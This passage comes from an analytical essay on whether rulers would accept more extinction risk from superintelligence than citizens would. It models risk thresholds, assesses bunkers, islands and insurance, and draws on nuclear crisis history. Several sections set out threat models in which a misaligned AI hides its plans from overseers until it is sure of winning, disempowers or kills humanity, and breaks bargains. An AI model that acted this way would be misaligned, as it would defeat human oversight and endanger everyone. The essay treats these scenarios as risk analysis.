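These inputs are very uncertain, so Jones also ran the model 10 million times with different values. The best amount to spend averaged 8.1 per cent of national income a year. In about a third of the runs it was zero, because the risk was tiny or the spending did little to reduce it.

A ruler might want more safety spending than a citizen would. Once a project is going ahead, preventing the disaster both saves a person's life and lets them enjoy the success, so lowering the risk by one percentage point is worth (g + K) / 100. In the running example, that is 0.11 for the citizen and 0.15 for the ruler with a private payoff. The ruler also pays for safety mostly with other people's money. Ruler and citizen can therefore disagree about whether to build superintelligence but both want it to be as safe as possible, at least when the safety measures do not delay the project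 or weaken the ruler's hold on it.

Protection removes this extra incentive. The same one-point reduction is worth 0.10 to a ruler who escapes half the loss and 0.05 to one who is fully protected, because the fully protected ruler stands to lose only the prize.

### Which citizen the ruler agrees with

In all of these figures, extinction counts as one death per person. Jones adds up the welfare of the whole population, but the population's size doesn't affect the answer. If success benefits everyone and failure kills everyone, doubling the number of people doubles both the gain and the loss. He points out that a 10 per cent chance of extinction is then equivalent to 10 per cent of people dying, since each person has a 10 per cent chance of death either way. He adds that many people think extinction is worse. Counting it as worse could lower the tolerable risk.

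Someone who counted every living person equally would therefore have the same 9.1 per cent threshold as the typical selfish citizen, as long as success benefited everyone equally. The ruler's private payoff of 4 would hardly affect the total in a country of millions.

Counting other people's lives matters more when only a few people receive the gain. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a race in which the winner takes everything but failure ruins both competitors. Each competitor counts only its own ruin, while a planner who cared about both would count the loss twice. With g = 1 and K = 10, and ignoring the cost of building the system, counting the second loss lowers the threshold from 9.1 to 4.8 per cent. If one ruler took the entire benefit and failure would kill a billion people, counting all their deaths would lower the threshold almost to zero.

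Future generations can matter even more. Extinction would deprive them of their whole lives, but they might lose little without AI if they would eventually become rich anyway. Suppose a citizen regards the loss of all future people as nine times as bad as the citizen's own death, so that K is 100, and thinks success would bring those people no further benefit. The citizen's threshold then falls from 9.1 to 1 per cent. A ruler who shared that concern but still wanted the private payoff would have a threshold of 4.8 per cent, and so would be more cautious than a selfish citizen.

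Self-interest does not provide that concern. *A simple model of AGI deployment risk* argues that governments and other actors who care mainly about their own survival should be willing to take a larger gamble on AI than humanity as a whole should, because they face more threats that the AI might remove. A person will die eventually even if nobody builds superintelligence, but humanity could continue for a very long time.

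Even otherwise selfish people commonly want their children to outlive them. *The Paradox of Doom* (2025) notes that people can partly offset their own mortality by having descendants, and that extinction removes this consolation. A ruler who hoped to found a dynasty would therefore lose more from extinction than from an assassination. Any citizen with children would likewise lose more from extinction than from dying alone, so concern for family raises K for both but does not necessarily bring their thresholds closer.

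Concern for the future can make people more or less cautious. With unlimited consumption and a relative risk aversion of 2, Jones finds that giving more weight to the future reduces the tolerable risk from 7.1 to 3.1 per cent. But if AI also halves the death rate, the same change raises the tolerable risk from 30.4 to 91.2 per cent, because all future generations would live longer too. That result depends on people never finding another way to live longer. If they could get the same benefit more safely later, future generations would lose much less if people refused the risk now.

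#### Bostrom's argument for existing people

*Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, by the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2026), considers only the interests of people alive today. It compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. Bostrom assumes that an average person has about 40 years left, and that medicine developed by a superintelligence could keep everyone as healthy as a 20-year-old and extend life expectancy to 1,400 years. Launching superintelligence would then increase the average person's expected lifespan if the chance of extinction were below about 97 per cent. In the running formula, g is 1,360 years and K is 40 years.

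At such a high threshold, the private payoff hardly matters. In the running example it was worth 40 per cent of the ruler's life, which here would be 16 years. Adding 16 years to the 1,360 years raises the threshold from 97.1 to 97.2 per cent. Ruler and citizen would agree almost perfectly, but both would accept a gamble that was very likely to kill everyone. A very large shared benefit can align their interests just as a shared danger can, and the result may be much worse for future generations.

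The 97 per cent figure depends on 1,400-year lives and on valuing a year in the distant future as much as next year. If people discount the future by 3 per cent a year, Bostrom's formula gives a threshold of about 44 per cent. *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* also includes a case in which success adds only 20 years of life and the threshold is 33.3 per cent. The private payoff matters again there and raises the ruler's threshold to 47.4 per cent.

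Adding up years of life in this way may also misrepresent what people want. Bostrom acknowledges that few people would accept a coin toss between doubling their remaining lifespan and dying at once, though the simple formula treats accepting and refusing as equally good. His threshold compares only launching immediately with never launching, and waiting may be better than either. If the initial risk is 50 per cent and safety research reduces it by a tenth each year, the best choice in his model is to wait more than nine years.

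In a footnote, Bostrom says that the probability of extinction can also stand for the expected share of people who would die. On that reading, a launch certain to kill 97 per cent of people would be acceptable under the model if the other 3 per cent could live for 1,400 years. Most people would probably reject that bargain, which suggests that adding up life-years leaves out much of what they care about, even when only living people are counted.

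Haggstrom, in *Full speed ahead!*, objects that the analysis ignores future generations and most of what living people want apart from their own well-being. He expects that the average person would refuse even a 1 per cent risk of an AI catastrophe in exchange for living to 1,000, though he cites no survey. He also thinks nobody should take such a gamble without the consent of a solid majority of the world's population. Under that rule, the decision would depend on the citizens' thresholds, and the ruler's would count no more than anyone else's.

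When critics of *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* raised similar objections on the forum LessWrong, Bostrom replied that he does not endorse the existing-people view all things considered, but he argued that it describes government decisions better than equal concern for all possible future people does. States, he noted, spend much more on their current populations than on preventing climate change or managing nuclear waste. One critic answered that caring less about future people is very different from being indifferent to extinction. The spending figures show that voters put themselves first, but they do not settle that dispute. A voter who gives future people only a small weight could still accept much less risk than one who gives them none, because there could be so many of them.

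## Whether anyone can shelter from a misaligned AI

In the running example, a shelter that spared the ruler half the loss raised the highest risk the ruler would accept from 33.3 to 50 per cent. Whether rulers could find such protection from a misaligned AI depends on the kind of disaster it caused and whether it aimed to leave anyone alive. Money, the most common form of protection, is the easiest to rule out.

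### Why nobody can insure against extinction

Insurance works by pooling risks. Suppose 100,000 households each own a $300,000 house with a 1 per cent chance of burning down this year. About 1,000 houses will burn, and rarely more than 1,100, so if every household pays $3,300, the insurer can replace every house that is lost. This works only if the insurer is still in business after the fires, the owners are alive to use the money, and the houses don't all burn at once.

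Now suppose there is a 1 per cent chance that a single fire destroys all 100,000 houses. Each household faces the same risk as before, but if the fire happened, the insurer would owe $30 billion after collecting only $330 million. Insurers prepare for regional disasters by buying cover from companies elsewhere, which spreads the loss over places the disaster missed. Extinction would leave no such places and no company to pay the claim.

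Life insurance is worth buying because the holder's family can spend the money, but extinction would kill the family too, leaving no one to receive the payout.

A payment could still be useful if it came before the disaster. Someone who expected extinction could borrow money now and promise to repay it, with generous interest, if the world still existed in 20 years. The money would make their remaining years more comfortable but would not replace the years they lost. Such a loan would be worth very little to a ruler who already had everything money could buy.

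Insurance is more useful in disasters that leave survivors. In *Catastrophe, Social Collapse, and Human Extinction*, the economist Hanson (2007) suggests creating special insurers or crisis managers for very large disasters. He thinks private organisations would store useful goods in advance if they could count on keeping their property. But he expects a severe crisis to weaken the institutions that protect property. A judge whose life is in danger may take a bribe, and people may stop trusting banks and paper money. After an AI takeover, property rights would also depend on whether the AI respected them, so a ruler who wanted protection would need physical shelter.

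### What a bunker can do

The philosopher Beckstead (2015), in *How much could refuges help us recover from a global catastrophe?*, looked for disasters in which a well-stocked refuge would be important to humanity's recovery and found very few. Many disasters would leave plenty of survivors outside the refuge. Others are cases of "overkill", in which the people inside would die too. Beckstead puts runaway AI in the overkill group because a hostile force that powerful would probably have little trouble killing any survivors.

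A ruler might value a refuge even if humanity could recover without it. If a war killed half a country's population, the species would recover without the people in the bunker, but the bunker would still have improved their own chances of survival. Beckstead's doubts about refuges therefore apply to a selfish ruler mainly in the overkill cases.

The shelters he describes vary widely in size but have fairly short time limits. His figures are more than a decade old.

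| Shelter | People | How long it can support them |
|---|---|---|
| Swiss communal bunkers | Roughly the whole population | 4.5 months of food |
| American nuclear submarine | More than 100 | More than 90 days underwater |
| Vivos private shelter | 1,000 in each large facility | 1 year of food |
| Radius private shelter | 8 to 200 adults | 6 months to 5 years, according to the maker |

These limits make sense for dangers that fade, such as radioactive fallout and some epidemics. A superintelligence that controlled the surface would probably grow stronger while the people underground used up their supplies, so they would emerge into a more dangerous world than the one they had left.

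A misaligned AI might not wait for people to come out of their shelters. Hanson imagines a refuge as a set of secret rooms deep in a mine, with some way to watch the surface and block the entrance. Such a place might stay hidden from looters, but it would be much harder to hide from a superintelligence, because builders keep plans, suppliers keep invoices and satellites photograph construction sites. One company, Radius, had built 1,100 shelters by 2010, about a third of them around Washington, DC.

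A ruler in a bunker would also need guards, engineers and doctors, who normally obey because they expect pay or promotion, or fear punishment. Hanson argues that people care less about their reputations when a crisis makes the future uncertain. Those employees might decide they no longer needed a ruler who could offer them nothing outside the bunker.

### How many people it would take to rebuild

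A ruler who hoped to found a dynasty from a bunker would need other people to survive too. Hanson assumes that humanity would need at least 100 survivors living close together, since groups of about 70 people seem to have founded the populations of Polynesia and the Americas. The survivors would probably begin as hunter-gatherers, and their descendants might take 20,000 years to return to today's population and productivity. If the survivors were too scattered to reach each other, humanity might need many thousands of them to avoid extinction.

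Hanson would therefore stock a refuge with hunter-gatherers and subsistence farmers, along with their tools. A ruler would be more likely to bring relatives, officials and soldiers. They might live out their lives underground or on the surface, but a group of 30 would probably die out within a few generations.

Hanson also offers a simple way to think about whether a disaster would leave anyone alive. Let T be the world's population, and let S be the number of people a disaster would kill if the supply of people were unlimited. If everyone is equally vulnerable, everyone dies once S reaches T. If people differ greatly in how well they can resist, the number of deaths, D, might instead follow this formula:

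1/D = 1/S + 1/T

If T is the total population and S is the severity of the disaster, the number of survivors is T² / (S + T). In a world of 8 billion people, a disaster with S equal to T would kill only half of them. To leave just 100 people alive, S would have to be about 80 million times as large as T. Hanson lists distance, stored wealth and military strength among the things that might help people resist. Rulers have more of these than most citizens.

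The formula is a guess about disasters such as wars and plagues, which do not usually single out the best-protected people. An intelligent adversary could look for survivors and attack them again by a different method. The more capable the adversary, the less differences in protection would matter, and the closer the result would be to the case where everyone dies together.

### Islands, submarines and space

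Remote islands avoid the bunker's time limit because people can grow food there. Matt Boyd and Nick Wilson studied which island nations could feed themselves after a nuclear war or volcanic eruption blocked much of the sunlight. The Irish Times' *Australia and New Zealand ‘best placed to survive nuclear apocalypse’* (2023) reported that they identified Australia, New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu as the most capable.

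Preserving modern life on these islands would take more than food. Boyd and Wilson point out that New Zealand has closed its only oil refinery, imports all its refined fuel and moves almost all its food by road. Without trade, the country might gradually return to something like an eighteenth-century farming society. A ruler who escaped there could survive but lose most of the comforts that made survival attractive.

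*No Place to Hide?* (Jehn, Rössler and colleagues, 2026) reviews research on nuclear war, pandemics, cyberattacks and several other global dangers, though not AI takeover, and concludes that no place on Earth is a complete refuge. During the Covid-19 pandemic, islands had 64.8 excess deaths per 100,000 people, compared with 194.3 elsewhere. But the isolation that helps islands keep out disease also leaves them far from help when their power grids fail.

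They also found that good government, social cohesion and low inequality helped societies withstand every kind of catastrophe they examined. A ruler could buy land on a well-governed island but would still depend on its farmers, engineers and hospitals. Much of the protection would come from a functioning society, which would also protect ordinary residents.

The sea is a much weaker barrier to an adversary that wants to cross it. Beckstead thinks even an engineered pandemic would not easily reach the more than 100 largely uncontacted peoples, unless a madman made a special effort to infect them, perhaps by spraying from aircraft. A superintelligence that wanted nobody left alive could make the same effort with far better planning and equipment.

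Submarines are harder to find than islands, but they have to return for food. *Isolated refuges for surviving global catastrophes* (2015) considers more permanent refuges, underground or in space, that would not depend on the Earth's surface. Their occupants could make food by chemical synthesis. An underground refuge would have to get rid of waste heat, perhaps by piping it into running groundwater or ice. That might work well after an asteroid impact, but an adversary could search for the heat.

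The distance to Mars would give colonists some warning and perhaps some time, but no lasting protection from an AI that was trying to kill them. A Mars colony would be safe from a nuclear winter on Earth, but until it could make its own spare parts, it would fail soon after the supply ships stopped. A self-sufficient colony would last longer, but it would run on computers, which an AI on Earth could reach by radio in less than half an hour. An AI that could also build spacecraft could follow the colonists to Mars.

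### A private defensive AI

A ruler might instead hope for a loyal AI that could fight off the misaligned one. The loyal AI would have to be about as capable as the misaligned one and already running when the attack began. A ruler who knew how to build such a system could have built it instead of the dangerous one. A defensive AI makes more sense as protection against a system built by a careless company or a rival state.

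Even then, the ruler's defender might be too weak. In a collection of quotations published by the campaign group ControlAI, Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, warns that "the strongest AI may pull ahead very quickly". He adds that nothing could restore the balance once AIs were more powerful than people. The defender would lose if the misaligned AI were the strongest.

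A ruler would have to trust any AI strong enough to defend against a misaligned one. In the same collection, Elon Musk, whose company xAI builds AI systems, says it would be foolish to assume that people could control something vastly more intelligent than themselves. That warning applies equally to a superintelligence assigned to protect a ruler. A weaker AI would be easier to control and could run a bunker's air supply or spot intruders, but it would mainly protect the ruler from other people.

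### The case that nobody would survive

Yudkowsky and Soares state their view in the title of their book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and make no exception for people with shelters. In a 2022 remark quoted by ControlAI, Yudkowsky compares losing a conflict with a highly capable AI to everyone on Earth dropping dead within the same second.

A misaligned AI that expected people to shut it down if they discovered its plans would have a reason to hide those plans until it was sure of winning. Rulers would then have no warning and no time to reach a shelter. Anyone already underground might still be a threat to the AI, since survivors could one day build a second AI to compete with it.

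The AI could also kill them without hunting them down, through the kind of by-product harm that worries Rendall and colleagues. If a superintelligence covered the land with machinery or made the air unbreathable while pursuing some other goal, people in a sealed bunker would live only until their supplies ran out.

According to a 2015 post on the blog of the charity evaluator GiveWell, every danger except possibly advanced AI is much less likely to cause outright extinction than a lesser global catastrophe. Most other dangers have no goal and stop when they run out of energy or victims.

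Whether a misaligned AI would kill everyone depends on both its abilities and its goals. If it were far more capable than all of humanity, it could probably reach any shelter. It is much less certain that it would try to, or that pursuing its other goals would kill everyone as a by-product.

### Why some people might survive

A superintelligence could take power without killing people. Paul Christiano, a former OpenAI researcher, warned in 2022 that powerful AI had a good chance of "deliberately and irreversibly disempowering humanity", according to ControlAI's collection. A ruler would then lose office and perhaps liberty, but might survive.

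A misaligned AI might keep people alive because they were useful. Hinton suggested in 2023, in a remark that ControlAI also quotes, that AI might need people to run its power stations at first, "but after that, maybe not". If so, an electrical engineer would have a better chance of surviving than a president, but only until machines could do the engineer's job.

In 2019, Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, suggested that AI might treat people as people treat animals, though he did not expect it to hate them. Humans look after some animals, farm others and destroy the habitats of many more without thinking about them. An animal's rank within its own group rarely affects how humans treat it, and a ruler's rank might matter just as little to an AI.

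The cognitive scientist Joscha Bach has raised the possibility of an AI "whimsical enough to leave a zoo for us". *Does Sam Altman Know What He's Creating?*, a profile of OpenAI's chief executive, reports that Altman feared in his youth that AI would colonise the universe and leave humans the solar system as a kind of nature reserve. He now calls that fear "so naive".

A superintelligence could keep a few thousand people alive with a tiny part of one planet's resources, but it would need a reason to do so. If it kept people alive out of curiosity or a weak concern for their welfare, it might choose them at random or keep everyone, and in either case a ruler would be no more likely to survive than a citizen.

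Rulers would have an advantage if the AI wanted to bargain. Before it was strong enough to win alone, it might want an army to stand aside or a government to supply more electricity and computers. A ruler could provide these in exchange for a promise of safety, while most citizens would have nothing comparable to offer. But nobody could enforce the promise once the AI no longer needed help. A ruler would have to believe that the AI valued keeping its word, which would be hard to justify when it already had goals its makers didn't intend.

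Shelters would be most useful against weaker systems. A misaligned AI well short of superintelligence might damage power grids or release a pathogen before people shut it down. A ruler with stored food and a remote house might live through a disaster that killed many citizens. A slow takeover by a more capable system would give the ruler time to reach the same house, but it could easily last longer than the food.

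These possibilities affect how much risk a ruler would accept. In the running example, suppose a quarter of AI disasters would leave the ruler alive, with a life half as good as today's. The ruler's expected loss then falls from 10 to 8.75, and the ruler's risk threshold rises from 33.3 to 36.4 per cent. If the ruler would survive half of the disasters, with a life 80 per cent as good as today's, the threshold would be 45.5 per cent.

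Citizens' thresholds would also rise if they had the same chance of surviving as the ruler. In the second case, the citizen's threshold would rise from 9.1 to 14.3 per cent. It would stay at 9.1 per cent if only the ruler had access to a shelter or a bargain.

### What AI company leaders have said about shelter

The leaders of AI companies can afford private shelters and know more about AI than most rulers do. Sam Altman of OpenAI has prepared for some kinds of disaster. KTVZ, an American television station, quotes him listing guns, gold, antibiotics, gas masks and a large piece of land in Big Sur, on the Californian coast.

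At a *Wall Street Journal* event, an interviewer asked Sam Altman whether he was worried enough about AI to have a bunker. According to Business Insider, he replied that he had "structures" but would not call them a bunker, and added that "none of this is gonna help if AGI goes wrong". AGI, or artificial general intelligence, usually means AI that can match people at most cognitive work. Business Insider treated the remark as a joke, but it fits what he had said elsewhere. Bove (2023) reported in *Sam Altman, the maker of ChatGPT ...* that Altman described the bad outcome as "lights-out for all of us".

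At a meeting in the summer of 2023, Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist, began a sentence with "Once we all get into the bunker", according to Futurism's *Hunker Down*. When a puzzled researcher interrupted, Sutskever explained that OpenAI would definitely build a bunker before releasing AGI, and that going inside would be optional. The account comes from people who spoke to the journalist Karen Hao for her book *Empire of AI* (2025).

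Hetzner and Ivanova (2025) report in *OpenAI ex-chief scientist planned for a doomsday bunker* that Sutskever thought the scientists who built such a powerful technology would need protection because governments all over the world would want it. He therefore expected to need shelter from other people, including rulers, and his remark is not evidence that he thought a bunker would keep out a superintelligence.

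## What leaders did when they shared the danger of nuclear war

Several leaders have had to decide how close to come to a nuclear war that might have killed them. Their choices are the closest we have to a historical test of shared exposure, because no ruler has yet had to decide whether to launch a superintelligence. Nuclear-armed states have avoided all-out war with each other, but their leaders have repeatedly taken risks that could have started one.

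### The crystal ball

In *Living with Nuclear Weapons* (1983), Albert Carnesale and five colleagues at Harvard imagined giving Europe's leaders a crystal ball in August 1914. If those leaders had seen 1918, with millions dead and the German, Austrian and Russian monarchies gone, they would probably have drawn back. They would have seen their own ruin as well as their countries', since Wilhelm II lost his throne and revolutionaries shot Nicholas II and his family. Leaders in the nuclear age have a crystal ball of sorts, because everyone knows roughly what a nuclear war would do.

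The political scientist Robert Jervis developed a similar idea into a theory in *The Meaning of the Nuclear Revolution* (1989). Once two states each have enough protected weapons to destroy the other even after being attacked, neither can win a war between them. Extra warheads add nothing to their safety, and no border or ally is worth the loss of the country. Jervis expected peace between the superpowers, few serious crises and little need to compete for military advantage.

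Gavin (2020) points out in *How Dangerous?* that nobody has used a nuclear weapon since August 1945, although eight more states have built them and nuclear-armed states have been through many crises and some wars.

But leaders may have had other reasons to avoid a world war. An essay published by the Cato Institute, an American think tank, argues that the Second World War had already taught Soviet leaders how terrible another would be. It cites the historian Vojtech Mastny, who found that the war plans of the Soviet Union and its allies all assumed that the West would attack first. If Soviet leaders had no wish to start a war, the long peace is little evidence of how well fear of nuclear weapons would restrain a ruler who did.

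Foresight is also of little use to leaders who lose control of events. An essay in the New York Review of Books compares Cold War nuclear plans with the railway timetables of 1914, which made war very hard to stop once armies had begun to mobilise. Those timetables took two or three days to unfold, while a nuclear war plan might take as little as 20 minutes.

### Rivalry under the same threat

Jervis's theory fits the peace much better than the arms race. In January 1981, the Department of Defense put the two sides' strategic arsenals at about 9,000 American and 7,000 Soviet warheads, far more than either needed to destroy the other's cities. Jervis thought such policies ignored the logic of nuclear weapons. In *The Myth of the Nuclear Revolution* (2020), Keir Lieber and Daryl Press argue that leaders had sound reasons to keep competing, because rivals keep improving their missiles and sensors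 and a state can therefore never be sure that its weapons would survive a first strike. Brendan Green, in *The Revolution That Failed* (2020), describes American officials in the 1970s who signed arms control agreements while seeking a technological advantage.

Another American think tank, the National Institute for Public Policy (NIPP, 2024), adds that the threat of mutual destruction has not made rival leaders think alike. It praises James Schlesinger, a defense secretary in the 1970s, for recognising that adversaries have their own values and habits. A planner who assumes that everyone fears the same things may misjudge what will restrain an adversary.

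China's leaders were content with a small arsenal for decades, but it has more than doubled since 2019, according to Zhang (2026), in *China's Nuclear Buildup*. Kristensen, Korda and colleagues (2026), in *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026*, estimate that China has about 600 warheads, with more in production. Many people in Washington think China is rushing towards parity. Zhang thinks Chinese leaders are matching their forces to whichever country they regard as the main adversary, as they have since the 1960s. On either view, the prospect of mutual destruction has not ended the competition.

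Leaders can bargain by raising a danger they share, a tactic called brinkmanship. In *Arms and Influence* (1966), the economist Thomas Schelling compared two nuclear powers to climbers roped together near a cliff. Neither can credibly threaten to jump, since both would die, but one can move closer to the edge, where either might slip, until the other gives way.

The threshold formula shows why brinkmanship can work. Suppose that winning a dispute is worth 1 to a leader and war would cost 10. The leader would lose by starting a war on purpose. But if a 5 per cent risk of war would make the rival back down, taking that risk is worth 0.95 × 1 − 0.05 × 10, or 0.45. A rival with the same private payoff as the ruler in the running example would accept much more risk, and so could hold out for longer. Neither would choose war, but the ruler whose interests differ most from the citizens' has the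 advantage.

These risks also accumulate. Ten crises with a 5 per cent risk each add up to a 40 per cent chance of at least one war. Rendall and colleagues consider it nearly certain that nuclear deterrence will fail in the long run, and they think its success so far has made states complacent.

### October 1962

In 1962 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, secretly sent nuclear missiles to Cuba. He wanted to protect Fidel Castro's government from an American invasion and to make up for the Soviet shortage of long-range missiles. When American spy planes photographed the launch sites in October, President John Kennedy ordered a naval blockade, demanded that the Soviets remove the missiles and prepared to invade Cuba.

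Both leaders had political stakes of their own. Khrushchev hoped for an easy success against a stronger rival. Kennedy had publicly warned against putting offensive weapons in Cuba, and congressional elections were weeks away. His brother Robert later recalled telling him that he would have been impeached if he had not acted. By Robert's account, the president agreed.

According to his aide Theodore Sorensen, Kennedy later said he had put the odds of the Soviet Union going to war at "somewhere between one out of three and even". Those are very high odds for a risk that could have killed Kennedy himself. Under the threshold formula, a one-in-three risk is worth taking only if the gain from success is at least half as large as the loss from disaster, and at even odds the gain must be at least as large as the loss.

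This calculation probably exaggerates Kennedy's daring. He did not accept the whole risk in one decision, he thought doing nothing was also dangerous, and the war he had in mind might not have destroyed Washington. Even so, his own estimate suggests that the danger to himself did not keep him from coming close to war.

On 26 October, Khrushchev sent Kennedy a private letter, preserved in *Department of State Telegram Transmitting Letter From Chairman Khrushchev to President Kennedy* (1962). He began by crediting Kennedy with some understanding of the situation and a sense of responsibility. Later in the letter, he compared the crisis to a knotted rope. The harder the two men pulled, the tighter the knot would become, until neither could untie it.

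They nearly lost control of events the next day, when a Soviet missile crew in Cuba shot down an American U-2 plane without Moscow's permission and killed the pilot. *Document Friday* (2010), a post on the National Security Archive's blog Unredacted, says that Soviet troops within 15 miles of the American base at Guantanamo Bay had nuclear cruise missiles that could have destroyed it in minutes. Kennedy did not know about these missiles when he was considering an invasion.

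President Kennedy decided not to retaliate after Soviet forces shot down an American U-2 spy plane over Cuba on 27 October 1962. That evening, Robert Kennedy told the Soviet ambassador that the United States would remove its missiles from Turkey within months, provided the promise stayed secret. On 28 October, Khrushchev agreed to withdraw the missiles from Cuba in return for a public American pledge not to invade the island.

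Khrushchev explained his decision to Castro two days later in a letter collected in *Cuban Missile Crisis* (Khrushchev and Castro, 1962). He wrote that a nuclear strike on the United States would have started a world war in which the Soviet Union and its allies would have suffered greatly and Cuba would have burned first. Communists, he added, did not struggle "in order to die". He did not mention his own safety, but he wrote that if he had refused a reasonable agreement, millions would probably have died and the survivors would have blamed their leaders for not preventing the war.

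Khrushchev's letter was meant to placate an angry ally, so it is not a reliable guide to what he felt. In it, he described fearing a war whose survivors would remember who had caused it. That fear could restrain even a ruler who expected to live through the war, so it differs from shared exposure, which depends on the ruler expecting to die.

Khrushchev also told Castro that leaders could not simply follow popular feeling, because the people did not know everything. Many Cubans wanted to keep the missiles, and Khrushchev thought that giving in to the angriest of them would probably have led to war. He was therefore more cautious than many of the Cubans his decision affected, though they were not his own citizens.

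Khrushchev's colleagues removed him in October 1964, partly because of his retreat over Cuba, though he lived in retirement until 1971. The National Security Archive (2018) criticises the popular version of the story, in which Kennedy stood firm until the Soviets "blinked". Secrecy about the trade involving the missiles in Turkey helped that version survive and spared Kennedy embarrassment. He was willing to compromise to avoid war, but he arranged the compromise to do himself as little political harm as possible.

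### Castro and Mao

Castro faced the same danger but reached a very different conclusion. On 26 October he warned Khrushchev that he expected an American attack within one to three days. If the Americans invaded to occupy Cuba, Castro wrote in *Fidel Castro's Letter*, that would be the moment "to eliminate this danger forever", however harsh and terrible the solution. An English translation from the Russian archives, *Telegram from Fidel Castro to N. S. Khrushchev* (1962), has softer wording, in which the moment would be right for "considering" such a step.

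Khrushchev understood this as a proposal to launch a nuclear strike first. When the Soviet ambassador, Aleksandr Alekseev, delivered Khrushchev's reply, Castro objected that he had meant a strike only if Cuba were under attack and Soviet people were dying alongside Cubans. Alekseev (1962), in *Cable from Soviet Ambassador to Cuba Alekseev to USSR Foreign Ministry*, reported telling Castro that Moscow had understood this condition, but that even then it should look for other means before using nuclear weapons. When Castro released the letter decades later, Deseret News' *Letter shows Castro opposed pre-emptive strike against U.S* (1990) also described the proposed strike as one to be launched only after an invasion.

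An invasion would have ended Castro's rule and perhaps his life, so he would have had little left to lose in a nuclear war that followed. Most Cubans would probably have survived an occupation but not a nuclear war. Castro and his citizens were equally exposed to nuclear war, but only he expected to lose nearly everything from an invasion alone.

Castro claimed to speak for all Cubans. He wrote to Khrushchev again on 31 October, saying that Cubans had known a nuclear war would annihilate them and had still not asked Khrushchev to withdraw the missiles (dwkcommentaries, *Fidel Castro—Nikita Khrushchev Messages During the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962*). Castro had not asked them, and not everyone remembers the crisis as he described it. In *He failed to immolate his people to end Yankee imperialism*, Coyula recalls staying with her grandmother as a child after her parents and brothers were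 mobilised, while people expected to disappear under a mushroom cloud.

The Soviets, however, controlled the weapons, and Unredacted suggests that Castro's zeal helped persuade Khrushchev to remove them. A ruler with more to lose can restrain a reckless ally, but only while the ally depends on that ruler for the weapons.

Mao Zedong had spoken even more calmly about mass death at a meeting of communist parties in Moscow in November 1957. He said that a nuclear war might kill half of humanity, but that the other half would survive, imperialism would be destroyed, the whole world would become socialist, and the population would recover in time. About 2.7 billion people were alive then, so he was talking about more than a billion deaths. But he was not accepting extinction, because he was arguing against people who thought a nuclear war would kill everyone.

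Some of this was probably bravado. China had no nuclear weapons until 1964, and seeming frightened of them would have given other countries more reason to threaten Mao. He was more careful when the danger came closer. In October 1969, after border fighting with the Soviet Union, Chinese leaders feared a surprise attack. Mao left Beijing for Wuhan, other leaders scattered to different cities, and the government opened border talks with Moscow.

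Castro did not control the weapons he wanted Khrushchev to use, and Mao had none in 1957, so their words do not prove what either would have done with nuclear weapons of his own. But they suggest two reasons why fear of annihilation can fail to restrain a ruler. A ruler who expects defeat and death anyway has little left to protect, and one who values a cause above any number of lives may count its victory as a gain even if half the world dies. K is small for the first and g is very large for the second, so the risk threshold could be close to 100 per cent for either.

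### Bunkers for governments

Governments also tried to ensure that some of their leaders would survive. The United States opened Raven Rock, a command post inside a Pennsylvania mountain, in 1953. It prepared another site at Mount Weather in Virginia and hid a bunker for Congress under the Greenbrier, a hotel in West Virginia, until the *Washington Post* exposed it in 1992. The Soviet Union built deep shelters in and around Moscow.

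Reaching a bunker in time was a serious problem. In 1963, the Pentagon proposed a command centre about a kilometre below Washington, close enough for leaders to get there quickly, but the government never built it. *Evolution of US Strategic Command and Control and Warning*, Wainstein's declassified history of 1945 to 1972, discusses command posts in all four of the periods it covers.

China's national command complex lies in the Western Hills near Beijing (Lewis, 2005, *Rumsfeld to Visit China's 2nd Artillery HQ*). In January 2025, the *Financial Times* reported that China was building a much larger complex southwest of the capital. American officials believed it would be a wartime command centre, and satellite images showed deep holes that might be for bunkers.

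Governments can justify sheltering their leaders on the grounds that it makes war less likely. If an enemy could prevent retaliation by killing a president, it would be tempted to strike first. The Department of Defense argued in 1981 that Soviet leaders must not think the American leadership was vulnerable to such an attack. A separate directive from President Carter, PD-58, covered improvements in the continuity of government.

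Shelters may also make rulers bolder. In a 1977 interview, Harold Brown, then the American defense secretary, warned that military and civil defence preparations could lead Soviet leaders to think their country could survive a nuclear war (reported in NZPA's *Soviet defence build-up ‘may mislead leaders’*). A leader with a private bunker might worry even less, since the bunker would protect them even if the country did not survive.

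The usual reply is that a ruler who survived in a bunker would have very little left to rule. Suppose a shelter gives the ruler in the running example an even chance of survival, but life afterwards would be only a fifth as good as today's. The ruler's expected loss then falls from 10 to 9, and the risk threshold rises only from 33.3 to 35.7 per cent.

The historical evidence favours the reply, though not conclusively. Soviet leaders had some of the deepest shelters in the world. But the National Security Archive's *Jimmy Carter's Controversial Nuclear Targeting Directive PD-59 Declassified* (2012) describes research that found they knew neither side could win a nuclear war and had little confidence that their country would survive one.

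### Why American planners aimed at the Soviet leadership

American officials disagreed about what Soviet leaders feared most. At a White House meeting in April 1979, Zbigniew Brzezinski, the national security adviser, and Cyrus Vance, the secretary of state, said it was the threat to the Soviet population. Harold Brown, the defense secretary, disagreed. A study for the Department of Defense had recommended making a Soviet victory look as improbable as possible "through Soviet eyes", with options for attacking military forces and the command system.

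President Jimmy Carter signed Presidential Directive 59 (PD-59) in July 1980. It instructed planners to aim an initial American response mainly at military and control targets, and to prepare options for attacking the Soviet system of political control. Defense Secretary Harold Brown defended the policy in the Defense Department's report of January 1981. He wrote that Soviet parity had put "the final nail in the coffin" of the idea that threatening cities would be enough. He argued that Soviet leaders most valued political and military control, their armed forces and the industry needed to sustain a war, and that the United States therefore had to be able to destroy the organs of Soviet leadership.

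This suggests Brown doubted that the deaths of Soviet citizens alone would restrain Soviet rulers. He did not rely on the rulers' fear of death either. In a message reported in the *Press* article *U.S. tries to calm N-strategy worries* (1980), he said that they should have no illusions about what a war would mean for "Soviet State power". The policy threatened the private benefits of ruling, because a leader who survived in a bunker could still lose the party, the army and the police.

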